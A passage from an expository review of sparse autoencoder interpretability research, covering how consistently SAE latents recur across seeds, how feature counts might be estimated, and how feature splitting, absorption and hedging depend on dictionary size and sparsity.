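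*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) disputes the pessimistic conclusion. Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M and report a consistency of 0.80. This score isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, which is just over half as high, because the two papers measure agreement differently. Song and colleagues average the similarity of all matched pairs, so a pair with a similarity of 0.4 still adds to the score, whereas Paulo and Belrose count it as no match. Song and colleagues also used smaller dictionaries on a different part of the network, and they selected the training settings that gave the highest agreement.

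Their results clearly show that agreement is higher for latents that are active more often. The average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest latents, which were active on at most 2.4 tokens per million, and 0.96 for the most common. Few latents were at either extreme, but the average also rose steadily through the groups in between.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent from one SAE had a close counterpart in about 75% of the others, but about half of the latents recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs and a tenth recurred in at most 5%. Their test for a counterpart is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it compares only decoder directions and allows several latents to share a counterpart.

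The unstable tenth of the latents matters less for reconstruction, since removing unstable latents did much less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents tend to respond to fragments of words, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, whereas stable ones more often respond to phrases or grammatical roles. The unstable latents are not random, because together they occupy much the same region of activation space in every SAE, although each SAE divides that region along different directions.

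Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, and the share of stable latents fell sharply. This is good evidence that the recurring latents reflect something the language model learned, because a bias of the SAE method alone should have produced recurring latents in the untrained model too.

The level of agreement still depends on the method. With an L1 penalty, 81% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, compared with 52% for TopK with about as many active latents. However, the L1 reconstruction was poorer, explaining 83% of the variance instead of 89%. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) raised agreement by replacing the encoder's single calculation with a separate search for the best combination of latents for each activation. Across four vision and language settings, their dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent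 than the average of six types of SAE.

### Agreement and dictionary size

In Pythia 160M, Paulo and Belrose found that the fraction of latents shared between SAEs trained with different seeds fell as they added latents. They conclude that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". If growing dictionaries were settling on a fixed set of latents, the shared fraction should rise.

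Gerasimov and colleagues found a less uniform trend in the nine layers they studied, three each from GPT-2, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. They compared dictionaries of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents. Between the smallest and the largest, the share of latents that recurred in at least 95% of runs rose in two layers and fell in seven, although it barely moved in two of the seven. The share rose from 42% to 63% in layer 4 of Pythia and fell from 68% to 51% in layer 18 of Gemma. In layer 7 of Pythia, it rose from 51% to 57% and then fell to 32%, and at the largest size almost half of the layer's latents recurred in hardly any runs.

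Insufficient training could explain some of the declines. Gerasimov and colleagues normally train on 1 billion tokens. By Gao and colleagues' rule for GPT-4, a dictionary four times larger needs about 2.5 times as many tokens. In GPT-2, longer training increased the share of stable latents, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Even a genuine decline in agreement between runs would be hard to interpret, because agreement can be low when a dictionary is too large or too small. Song and colleagues showed this with artificial data, for which they chose the true features and could compare the latents with them. When the dictionary had as many latents as features, TopK SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly, with a similarity of 0.97. With 160 latents for 80 features, the best latents still matched the features well, at 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77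 because each run filled its spare latents differently. With 80 latents for 800 features, agreement was 0.60 because no run had room for all the features.

Comparing latents across dictionary sizes tests more directly whether they have stopped changing. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compares two dictionaries, one twice the size of the other, for a model trained on molecules. In the first layer, over 80% of the smaller dictionary's latents have a counterpart in the larger one with a similarity above 0.9. In deeper layers, only 55–65% do, although the average similarity is still about 0.90. Most latents therefore change little when the dictionary doubles, but a large minority in the deeper layers change noticeably.

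### A capture-recapture estimate

The overlap between two samples can be used to estimate the size of a population. Suppose ecologists catch 100 fish in a lake, tag them and release them. If 20 of the next 100 fish they catch have tags, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population, so the lake has about 500 fish.

Two dictionaries can take the place of the two catches. If each has n latents and they share a fraction s, then each has presumably found a fraction s of the features, and the total is

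N ≈ n/s

The formula gives an estimate of 32,768/0.42, or about 78,000 features, for the two Pythia dictionaries and about 437,000 for Llama 3 8B. It depends on several assumptions, and the seed experiments contradict most of them.

Estimating the number of features from the overlap between two dictionaries assumes that every feature is equally easy to find. If this were true, a latent would have a 58% chance of being absent from any one other dictionary and about a 1% chance (0.58⁸) of being absent from eight others. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries and found that about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight. Some features must therefore be much easier to find than others, as one would expect if frequent features are easier to learn. The easy ones appear in both dictionaries and increase the overlap, which makes the estimate too low.

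A simple correction is to assume two groups of features, one that every run finds and one whose members each have the same small chance q of being found. If h is the share of a dictionary's latents that belong to the first group, the two observations give

h + (1 − h)q = 0.42

(1 − h)(1 − q)⁸ = 0.35

The solution is h ≈ 0.38 and q ≈ 0.07. Every run would then find the same set of about 12,000 features and have a 7% chance of finding each of about 290,000 others. The total of roughly 300,000 is four times the original estimate.

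Even this total is uncertain. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of latents unique to one dictionary falls slowly as they add seeds, and that a curve levelling off above zero fits the decline better than one that reaches zero. If some latents never recur however many dictionaries one trains, the estimate has no upper limit. Dismissing the rarely recurring latents as arbitrary would leave only the 12,000.

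Capture-recapture assumes that a researcher can recognise a recapture. A tag identifies a recaptured fish, but whether two latents match depends on a similarity threshold, and a stricter threshold lowers s and raises the estimate. Similar directions may not be enough to establish a match either. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies the vision model DINOv2, proposes also reporting for how many matched pairs removing either latent has the same effect on the model's output.

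Runs can also find the same structure with different latents. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. A dictionary with one latent per feature would then have an s of 0.85, and the formula would give 118 features instead of 100.

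The formula assumes that each latent is one feature, but feature splitting makes that doubtful. If one run splits a San Francisco feature into districts and another splits it into topics, the formula treats the mismatched latents as evidence of undiscovered features. It also can't give a total below n, because s is at most 1. In Song and colleagues' experiment, which had 160 latents and 80 features, it would give at least 160, whatever the overlap.

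If a model has a fixed number of features, estimates of that number should stay the same as the dictionary grows. With 78,000 equally findable features, two dictionaries of 65,536 latents should share 84% of their latents, twice the fraction at 32,768. In Pythia, the shared fraction falls as the dictionary grows, so doubling the dictionary size more than doubles the estimate. The estimate therefore depends on the dictionary size it was supposed to help choose.

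## The view that a model has a definite number of features

The most ambitious answer is that each layer of a language model has a fixed list of features, and that a large enough dictionary will recover all of them. In a January 2024 update, Anthropic called it an important open question whether researchers could find evidence for a "strong superposition hypothesis" or whether features are only a useful abstraction. The update doesn't define the hypothesis, but a natural reading is based on the sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where each f is the strength of a feature and each w is its direction. On this reading, the same features and directions appear in the sum for every text, only a few strengths are above zero on any given token, and the sum has a finite number of terms, M. This M would be the natural number of features in that layer.

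On this view, feature splitting happens because small dictionaries lack room for every feature. In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at the AI company Conjecture wrote in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* that a dictionary with too few latents would contain either only the most common features or mixtures of features that tend to occur together. The finest latents would then be the real features, and the coarser ones would be blends of them.

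Blending could explain why the latent for "the" in mathematical prose splits into versions for machine learning, abstract algebra and gravitation. Suppose the model has a separate feature for each subject, only one is present at a time, and each pair of directions has a cosine similarity of 0.5. The best direction for a single latent covering all three is their average, which captures two thirds of each feature's squared length and leaves a third as error. Three latents would remove the error, but they would also point in similar directions and look like special cases of the old latent, as the latents in Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries do.

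### Why sparse data can have only one explanation

Many different sets of directions can reproduce the same activations if any number of them may be active. Sparsity can remove this freedom. If exactly one feature is present on each token, every activation lies on a ray from the origin, with one ray per feature. Given enough activations, we can count the rays, even if there are more rays than dimensions. If two features are present on each token, each activation lies in the flat wedge between two rays. For example, if three features point along the edges that meet in the corner of a room, the activations cover the floor and two walls, and we can find the features from the edges where these surfaces meet.

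The number of active features must be small relative to the number of dimensions. Suppose two different sums of at most k features gave the same activation. Subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that cancels to zero. This is impossible if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others. Randomly chosen directions meet this condition as long as 2k is no larger than the number of dimensions. With 32 active features, 64 dimensions would be enough, and GPT-2 small has 768. The activation (3, 4) in the earlier example had two explanations because two latents could be active in only two dimensions.

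Extra dimensions do not help if one feature's direction is an exact sum of two others, since those three directions always lie in a plane. The data must also be varied enough to distinguish the features. Even then, the order of the features and the lengths of their directions remain arbitrary, but neither affects the count.

These conditions are easier to state when M is known, and earlier uniqueness theorems generally assumed that it was. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove a version in which it is unknown. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of features with strengths of zero or more, and that

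- the number of features present on a token has a fixed limit, which does not grow with M
- a feature has a substantial strength, on average, when it is present
- the directions of any two features are almost at right angles
- any two features rarely occur together, so that of the tokens with one feature, a share far below 1/√M also have the other.

Under these conditions, the smallest set of features is unique, up to small errors in the directions. Any other decomposition that meets the conditions represents each feature in the smallest set by one feature or by a separate group of features whose weighted sum gives that feature's direction. Chen and colleagues equate such groups with feature splitting.

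The theorem therefore gives a definite number, but it only partly supports the idea that the finest latents are the real features. It applies only to decompositions that reproduce the activations exactly, and a dictionary too small to do this may well contain blends of features. Once a dictionary is exact, further splitting only breaks real features into pieces. No SAE reconstructs a language model's activations exactly, so a researcher can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular split has separated two features or broken up one.

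The limit on features occurring together is also hard to meet in language. With a million features, 1/√M is one in a thousand. If a model has one feature for physicists and another for Richard Feynman, the first is presumably present on nearly every token where the second is. Such pairs of general and specific features far exceed the limit, and they are common in the examples of splitting.

### Recovering features that researchers planted

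Even if only one set of features fits the data, training might fail to find it. To test this, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge created artificial activations from 512 features, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. Each activation summed about five features on average, with random strengths between 0 and 1, and some features were more common than others. They then trained SAEs with an L1 penalty, using only the activations.

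Conjecture's researchers measured success by finding the latent most similar to each planted feature and averaging these cosine similarities. With a suitable penalty, the SAEs recovered the features almost completely. This worked across an almost tenfold range of penalties and with dictionaries of 512 to 4,096 latents, although the average similarity fell slowly as the dictionary grew. Conjecture's report describes the result as a slight surprise, because an SAE might have reconstructed the activations well with the wrong directions. Other researchers reproduced the result in *replication conjecture's sparse coding in toy models*.

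This is good evidence that a simple SAE can find discrete features when they exist and that a dictionary several times too large does little harm. However, the task was easier than finding features in a language model, because each feature occurred independently of the others on any given example. The procedure was meant to make some features occur together, but it only gave them related frequencies.

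Chen and colleagues studied a training method that adjusts each latent's offset so that the latent is active on a chosen share of tokens. They proved that a simplified version of the method recovers every feature if the dictionary is large enough, meaning that each feature has at least one latent pointing in almost exactly the same direction. The simplified version assumes random feature directions, features of roughly equal frequency, a fixed offset, and an SAE output so small that each latent learns independently of the others.

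An experiment with 256 planted features in 48 dimensions tested the limit on features occurring together. For 256 features, 1/√M is about 6%, and the share of features recovered fell sharply as the overlap approached that value. The experiment used 2,048 latents, eight for every feature, so a researcher who counted latents would get an answer eight times too high, even if every feature had been recovered.

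Chen and colleagues applied a more practical version of the method to language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Its latents recurred across random seeds more often than those of TopK SAEs, so they are more reliable. But researchers did not plant the features of these language models, so they have no list to check the latents against.

### Estimating the number without knowing the answer

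Sharkey, Braun and Millidge wanted a way to choose the dictionary size for a real model, where M is unknown. In the artificial data, they found three signs of the right size that can be detected without knowing the planted directions.

One sign was dead latents, which were almost absent in dictionaries with no more latents than features because each latent had something to represent. They appeared when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong. At the strongest penalty that still allowed a dictionary without dead latents, the largest such dictionary had exactly 512 latents.

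Another sign came from strengthening the sparsity penalty step by step. The reconstruction error stayed roughly constant over a range of penalties and then jumped. A dictionary with too few latents should have no such flat stretch, because any extra sparsity makes its reconstruction worse.

They also compared each dictionary with larger ones. They reasoned that two dictionaries that both contain all the features should agree closely, because there is only one correct answer, while a dictionary of blends should agree less well with a larger one, because there are many ways to be wrong. Agreement should therefore peak when the smaller dictionary is the right size. This peak is a less reliable sign if a small dictionary learns the most common features exactly instead of blending them, since it would then agree with larger dictionaries too.

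They applied all three tests to a language model with six layers and 31 million parameters, using 1,024-dimensional activations from inside one of its layers.

| Test | Expected sign of the right size | Result in the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Dead latents | Dead latents appear just above this size | No dead latents, even in a dictionary of 102,400 |
| Response to the penalty | The error is flat over a range of penalties | A sharp drop in the loss at about 1,000 latents and a flat region at about 32,000, but no clear peak |
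| Agreement with larger dictionaries | Average similarity peaks | Average similarity never above about 0.4 |

The tests give different results. If the absence of dead latents meant that the dictionary was still too small, the layer would have more than 100,000 features, or about 100 for each dimension of the activations. Conjecture's report calls this very weak and tentative evidence. An author later regretted giving the figure because many readers had taken it too seriously.

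There are good reasons to distrust it. The same author strongly suspected that the SAEs were undertrained. They were trained on about 15 million activations, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues normally use a billion. The training objective also divided the penalty on latent activity by the number of latents, so at the same setting the penalty on each latent was 100 times weaker in a dictionary of 102,400 than in one of 1,024. A weaker penalty makes latents less likely to die. The researchers tried many settings, but dividing the penalty this way made the right ones harder to find.

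In early 2023 the researchers tried a much smaller language model, with 64-dimensional activations. *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* said the results looked much more like those from artificial data, and suggested "very, very tentatively" that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features. The researchers estimated that about 600 of these features were easy to label, including one for the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr".

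This estimate is the closest that anyone in this line of work came to a definite number of features for a language model, but not all of the dictionary's latents clearly correspond to single features. In a random sample of 31 latents, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, in *Minor sparse coding update*, marked six as definitely or possibly responding to unrelated things. One of the six was active on "Eqs", short for equations, and on fragments of words about the brain. A dictionary of the right size that had finished training should not contain such mixtures. The same sample includes separate latents for "score" as in upvotes and for "score" in science or music, which could be two real features or one feature that the SAE split.

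### How many features a network can compute

The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so geometry alone allows the number of features, M, to be extremely large. The network's parameters set a tighter limit, because the network has to compute the features as well as store them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) derives such a limit for networks that compute many yes-or-no features at once. In its main example, each output feature is present when two particular input features are both present. For instance, "restaurant in Paris" might be present when "restaurant" and "Paris" are.

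Adler and Shavit find a lower bound on the number of bits, b, needed to specify a network's parameters by counting the tasks the network can perform. The parameters have at most 2^b settings, so the network can perform at most 2^b tasks. A task here specifies m output features and their order. Since m features have m! orders, there are at least m! tasks. For each task to have a setting that performs it, b must be at least log₂(m!), which is roughly m·log₂ m. Adler and Shavit extend this argument to networks that make errors on some inputs.

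In a network whose layers are square tables of weights, the number of parameters grows with the square of w, the number of neurons. The largest possible number of features therefore grows as w²/log w. Doubling the neurons allows slightly less than four times as many features, whereas it would square the number of nearly perpendicular directions. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit, so the limit is nearly exact for the tasks they study.

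For a language model, the limit is much looser. In the 31-million-parameter model, a table of 256 × 1,024 weights produces the activations from the layer's input. If each weight stores 16 bits, the table holds about 4.2 million bits, and log₂(m!) reaches that value at about 254,000 features. With 4 bits per weight, the limit would be about 71,000. The estimate of more than 100,000 features falls between the two, so this calculation neither confirms it nor rules it out. Earlier layers also help compute the features, which would raise the limit.

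The limit also depends on treating the same features in a different order as a different task. Without that assumption, and with some errors allowed, Adler and Shavit can prove only that the number of bits must grow in proportion to m, which permits more features. The argument applies to the whole set of tasks that one architecture could be trained to do, and not to a single trained model, because a particular task may have a much shorter description than most tasks of its kind. Adler and Shavit sketch, but do not prove, an extension to language models in which training on differently shuffled text would have to produce different models.

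The bound on how much a network with limited parameters can compute makes endlessly many separately computed features implausible, which partly supports the view that a model has a definite number of features. But the number could be finite without being definite, because there could be several equally good ways to divide the network's computation into features.

### Features too rare to find

If M exists, it could be far larger than the number of features in the largest dictionaries. Chris Olah argued this in an Anthropic update in July 2024. Researchers there had counted about 13 million features in Claude, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude can also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and about which streets cross. Olah estimates that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which suggests at least a hundred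 times as many features, or more than a billion.

He adds that there may be many features for memorised passages, each occurring very rarely. He compares all these rare features to dark matter because they could make up most of what a model represents, yet remain almost invisible. Researchers may never find features below a certain frequency unless dictionary learning becomes far more efficient.

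Part of the difficulty is a shortage of data. A feature that occurs on one token in 10 billion would appear only once or twice in the 16 billion tokens used to train the largest Gemma Scope dictionaries. An SAE would have almost no examples to learn it from, even if it had an unused latent. Learning such features would also require larger dictionaries, because rarer concepts get their own latents only as the dictionary grows.

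A long tail of rare features would explain much of the evidence from scaling. It would smooth out any knee in the scaling curve, so the lack of a knee doesn't count against a definite number of features far larger than the dictionaries tested. Two SAEs trained with different seeds would both find the common features but would find different samples of the rare ones, which fits the higher agreement that Song and colleagues measured for frequently active latents.

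The estimate of a hundredfold or more is weaker than the general argument. It assumes that everything a model knows about needs its own feature, but a combination of features may be enough, as in the New York City example. If the features for two streets together represent their corner, a model needs only 1,000 features to represent every corner in a city with 1,000 streets. The number of facts Claude can recall is evidence of how much it stores, but not of how many separate directions it uses.

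### What the recovery results assume

The planted-feature experiments and Chen and colleagues' theorems start with activations built by adding up discrete features. They show that SAEs can recover such features under suitable conditions, but they can't show that a language model's activations have this form, which is the point in dispute. Conjecture acknowledges in its report that they may not, when it lists reasons why the language model might have behaved unlike the artificial data. One reason is that real data may lack consistent features, and that a spread of directions may represent a feature better than a single direction does.

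An SAE returns latents whether or not the activations are built from a fixed list of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that standard measures of SAE quality are broadly similar for trained language models and for models with random weights. Good scores are therefore poor evidence for a fixed list of learned features. The latents may still be meaningful, because some of the structure in the text survives in an untrained model's activations. Agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds is better evidence, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that it dropped sharply in an untrained model.

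Features that vary continuously are another difficulty. In the same July 2024 update from Anthropic, Olah discusses how a model might represent the days of the week. If "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, the days may be points on a continuous curve. Counting every direction along the curve as a feature would give infinitely many. Someone who believes in a definite number can count the whole curve as one feature, but must then give up the claim that the finest latents are the real ones, because a larger dictionary could always divide the curve more finely. The author who regretted the figure of 100,000 had also come to think that SAE latents are "probably too granular". He thinks SAEs find directions that are separable in the activations, which need not be the ones the network uses.

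None of this refutes the strong superposition hypothesis. The number of features in a layer could be fixed at several billion even if no one ever trains a dictionary large enough to find them. But if every failure to find all the features means only that there are more of them, scaling experiments on large models can't count against the hypothesis. Its defenders need other evidence, such as the "bounce" in description length that Anthropic proposed, or results from models small enough for a dictionary to hold every feature.

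The evidence from small models is mixed. The language model with 64-dimensional activations may have had a countable set of features, but the researchers described the result as very tentative. Anthropic looked for such a set in even simpler networks, with 16 to 64 neurons per layer, that classify handwritten digits. Many latents were interpretable. They matched particular ways of drawing a digit and raised the network's score for that digit. The researchers had hoped for an "elbow" in the reconstruction error as they increased the number of latents or the number active at once, but they found none. A low error required either many active latents per image or a dictionary about as large as the set of images. The researchers could not tell whether the latents were the network's own features or clusters of similar drawings. They also suggested that very small networks may be unusual and lack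 crisp abstractions, in which case the missing elbow would be weak evidence about language models.

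## The view that splitting is an artefact and the true number is smaller

Feature splitting is also consistent with a smaller true number of features. The general latents may be closer to the real features, and the narrow latents in a large dictionary may be combinations of those features, which training produces because they reduce the number of active latents. A layer would then have a modest set of features that the model reuses in many combinations. Much of the growth from thousands of latents to millions would come from the sparsity objective, and a better objective would reveal fewer features.

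In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) defend part of this view. They blame the problems of large SAEs on "myopic training objectives" rather than a fundamental limit. They hope to train dictionaries of any size, and they don't claim that the number of features is small.

### Six features and nine latents

Suppose a layer represents coloured shapes with six features, one for each of three colours and three shapes. The feature directions are orthogonal unit vectors, and the activation for a red triangle is r + t, the sum of the directions for red and triangle. A dictionary with one latent per feature reconstructs all nine coloured shapes exactly, with two active latents each time. A dictionary with one latent per coloured shape also reconstructs them exactly, but with only one active latent.

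Both dictionaries can reconstruct the activations exactly, so they differ only in sparsity. Under an L1 penalty, the separate latents for red and triangle each have strength 1, for a total of 2. The combined latent points along (r + t)/√2 and has strength √2, or about 1.41, so its penalty is 29% lower. With TopK and k = 1, a single colour or shape latent leaves half of the activation's squared length unexplained, while a combined latent explains all of it. With k = 2, the six colour and shape latents are enough, but a combined latent leaves room for another feature if the token has one.

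Representing combinations of features takes more latents than representing the features separately. Ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes make 30 features but 1,000 combinations. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six latents can represent every colour and shape separately but only six of the nine possible objects, so separate latents are the better choice. Combining therefore becomes more favourable as the dictionary grows.

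This could explain the smooth scaling curves. If k is too small to cover all the features active on a token, each larger dictionary can lower the error by adding latents for rarer combinations of features, long after every real feature has a latent. It could also explain why SAEs trained with different random seeds disagree most about rare latents, since each run could learn different combinations.

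### How a general latent loses cases

Sparsity can also distort general latents that survive in a large dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. It arises when one feature is present only if another is, just as the word "short" is present only if a word starting with S is.

Let u be the direction for "starts with S" and v the direction for "short", again at right angles and of length one. Other words with S have the activation u, and "short" has u + v. In the ideal dictionary, one latent has direction u, the other has direction v, and both are active on "short". Chanin and colleagues consider a family of alternatives, in which a number δ between 0 and 1 measures the absorption:

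- The general latent keeps the direction u, but its strength on "short" falls from 1 to 1 − δ.
- The "short" latent keeps its strength of 1, but its direction becomes v + δu.

The reconstruction of "short" is (1 − δ)u + v + δu = u + v, which is exact for every δ. The total strength of the two latents is 2 − δ, so the penalty is lowest at δ = 1, where the general latent does not fire on "short" and the specific latent supplies the S.

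In an artificial example where the general feature occurs on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, full absorption cuts the average penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. This assumes that the second direction can be longer than one, which many SAEs forbid. If its length is fixed at one, the "short" latent needs a strength of √2, and absorption reduces the average penalty only to 0.27. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on such data and found the predicted gap in the general latent. When they made the two features independent, the SAE recovered both perfectly.

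A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but absorption still frees one of its k places for another latent. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern with BatchTopK, a variant that keeps the largest strengths across a batch of tokens, so that k is the average number of active latents per token. They also found milder absorption when the general feature varies in strength or the specific feature sometimes occurs without it. The general latent is then weaker when both features occur, but not always zero.

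"A is for Absorption" looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B using the Gemma Scope SAEs. The model had to name the first letter of a word. For each letter, the paper trained a linear probe, a simple classifier based on a single direction in the activations, and compared it with the most similar SAE latent. None of the SAEs had latents that identified first letters as accurately as the probes did.

One latent in a dictionary of about 16,000 seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short". A second latent, for variants of the word "short", activated instead. Its direction was about a fifth as similar to the S probe as the first latent's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction. Setting the second latent to zero damaged the model's answer far more than zeroing any other. When the researchers first removed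 the S component from its direction, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore used the S component even though the first latent was inactive.

Chanin and colleagues then measured an absorption rate. This is the share of correctly probed words for which none of the letter's main latents activate and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. The rate is probably an underestimate, because it misses cases where the main latent is only weakened or several latents share the absorbed direction. They measured it only in the first 18 of the model's 26 layers, because by later layers the model has moved the information about the letter to another token.

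Absorption is strong evidence that latents can differ from features, but it doesn't by itself mean that latents outnumber features. The artificial example had as many latents as features, and only the latents' roles were wrong. The count would be too high only if "short" were not itself a feature and its latent merely combined the letter with other reusable properties. The experiment establishes that the latent contains the S feature, but not that the rest of it consists of other general features.

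The strength of the penalty also influences how many latents a group of related concepts receives. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study a penalty of λ for each active latent and ask when a single shared latent for fruit is cheaper than separate ones for apple, banana and pear. Suppose m of the fruits are present at once, and each has a component of length α that the shared direction misses. Separate latents cost mλ. The shared latent costs λ plus an error of mα², so it is cheaper when

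λ > α²m/(m − 1)

Zhang and colleagues derive this boundary, and in artificial data the switch came within 15% of it in all 30 settings they tried. The shared latent never gives a lower loss when only one fruit is present. This fits the first-letter results, since a token is only one word at a time. The number of latents for fruit depends on λ here, although the features stay the same.

### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

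Bussmann and colleagues changed the training objective to protect general latents. Their Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries of increasing size. In their main experiment, these consist of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents, and then all 65,536. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activations using only its own latents, and training minimises the sum of the errors.

This penalizes absorption. If the smallest dictionary contains the latent for S but not the one for "short", it reconstructs "short" badly unless the S latent is active on that word. In a language model trained on children's stories, a standard SAE with 300 latents had one for female words. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on the name "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for female names without such gaps, as well as separate latents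 for "Lily" and "Sue".

Bussmann and colleagues also compared Matryoshka SAEs with standard ones on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The figures below are for dictionaries of 65,536 latents with an average of 40 active.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The absorption rates come from SAEBench, a standard set of tests. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that SAEBench measures each latent's contribution to the probe's direction instead of removing latents from the model, so its rates are not comparable with those in "A is for Absorption".

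The repair slightly worsens reconstruction and lengthens training by about 50%. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 16,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost all measures, while other types often got worse. This is good evidence that much of the damage in large dictionaries comes from the training objective. But the first-letter task has an unusually clear hierarchy, and Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other types on models that play chess and Othello, where researchers can compare latents with known properties of the board. Bussmann and colleagues think the chess model's small activation vectors, with 512 entries, may partly explain this.

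The researcher also has to choose the sizes of the inner dictionaries. For the coloured shapes, an inner dictionary of six latents would encourage separate latents for colours and shapes, but one of nine would have room for all the combinations. An inner dictionary of three would be too small for either.

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies what happens when a dictionary is too small. Suppose it has one latent for two features, and the second is present on a fifth of the tokens that have the first and nowhere else. The latent that minimises the error combines the first feature with about a quarter as much of the second, because this reduces the error on the tokens with both. If the first feature is present on 25% of tokens and both have strength 1, including the second feature lowers the average squared error from 0.05 to about 0.04. If the two features are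 negatively correlated, the latent contains a negative amount of the second.

The paper calls this mixing hedging. It is worse in small dictionaries, while absorption is worse in large ones, so a standard SAE of any size is likely to have at least one of these problems. The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are small enough for hedging to occur. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving them less weight, so that the positive mixing from hedging cancels the negative mixing from absorption. This worked almost perfectly in an artificial example. In Gemma 2 2B, moderately lower weights improved several scores, but both problems remained.

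### Whether there is a correct sparsity level

The choice between six and nine latents for the coloured shapes depends on k. If researchers knew how many features were present on an average token, they could set k to match and remove some of the incentive to combine features.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that there is a correct value for k, the number of latents active per input, and that most SAEs set it too low. They trained SAEs with 50 latents on artificial data built from 50 correlated features, with an average of 11 present in each sample. With k = 11, the SAE recovered the features exactly. With k = 18, some latents mixed features, but many were correct. With k = 5, every latent mixed several features.

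This problem was not visible in the reconstruction error. At k = 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary with the true directions had an error of 4.88. Researchers usually prefer the SAE with the lowest error at a given k, which here would mean rejecting the correct dictionary. The LessWrong post *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* makes the strong claim, based on a toy model, that only the true k is valid.

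The true k is unknown for real models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking for the k that gives the lowest average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents. When many latents contain pieces of the same features, their directions become more similar, which raises this average. In tests on artificial data, the k with the lowest average was the true k.

They then trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. In both, the overlap rose sharply when k fell below about 200. Dictionaries with k near 200 also did best on a benchmark of over 100 classification tasks in which the classifier can use only a few latents. This agreement is good evidence that a much smaller k harms the latents. Most public SAEs average fewer than 100 active latents. The Matryoshka comparison at 40 active latents used a layer where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate the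 right number to be 200 to 250, so some of the absorption in the standard SAE may be due to its low k.

The evidence for one exact value is weaker. In an early layer of Gemma, the overlap was almost flat over a wide range above 200, and the researchers recommend their measure more for ruling out bad values than for finding the best one. In a middle layer, the lowest overlap was near 200 for BatchTopK but between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU, the type used in Gemma Scope, although the number of features active on a token should not depend on the type of SAE. At k = 750, some latents seemed to be active too often and others not often enough, so one setting may not suit them all. An automatic search for the best k worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

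Other tasks suggest other values. In *A is for Absorption*, the first-letter latents of Gemma 2 2B were cleanest with 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, well below 200. Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring an optimum from this, because the results differ between letters. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes a toy model in which training with both a low and a high k simultaneously recovers the true features, so it may be wrong to look for a single k.

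The best k depends on dictionary size, which is the main difficulty for counting features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 25 latents for their 50 artificial features, the overlap was lowest at a k near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present, instead of 11. To use the correct k to find the right dictionary size, a researcher would already need to know that size.

### Whether repaired dictionaries stop growing

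If splitting is mainly an artefact, a better objective should produce a dictionary size beyond which extra latents have nothing left to represent. The Matryoshka results don't fit this prediction. Matryoshka training preserves general latents that a standard SAE would damage, but specific latents, such as those for "Lily" and "Sue", still appear beside them.

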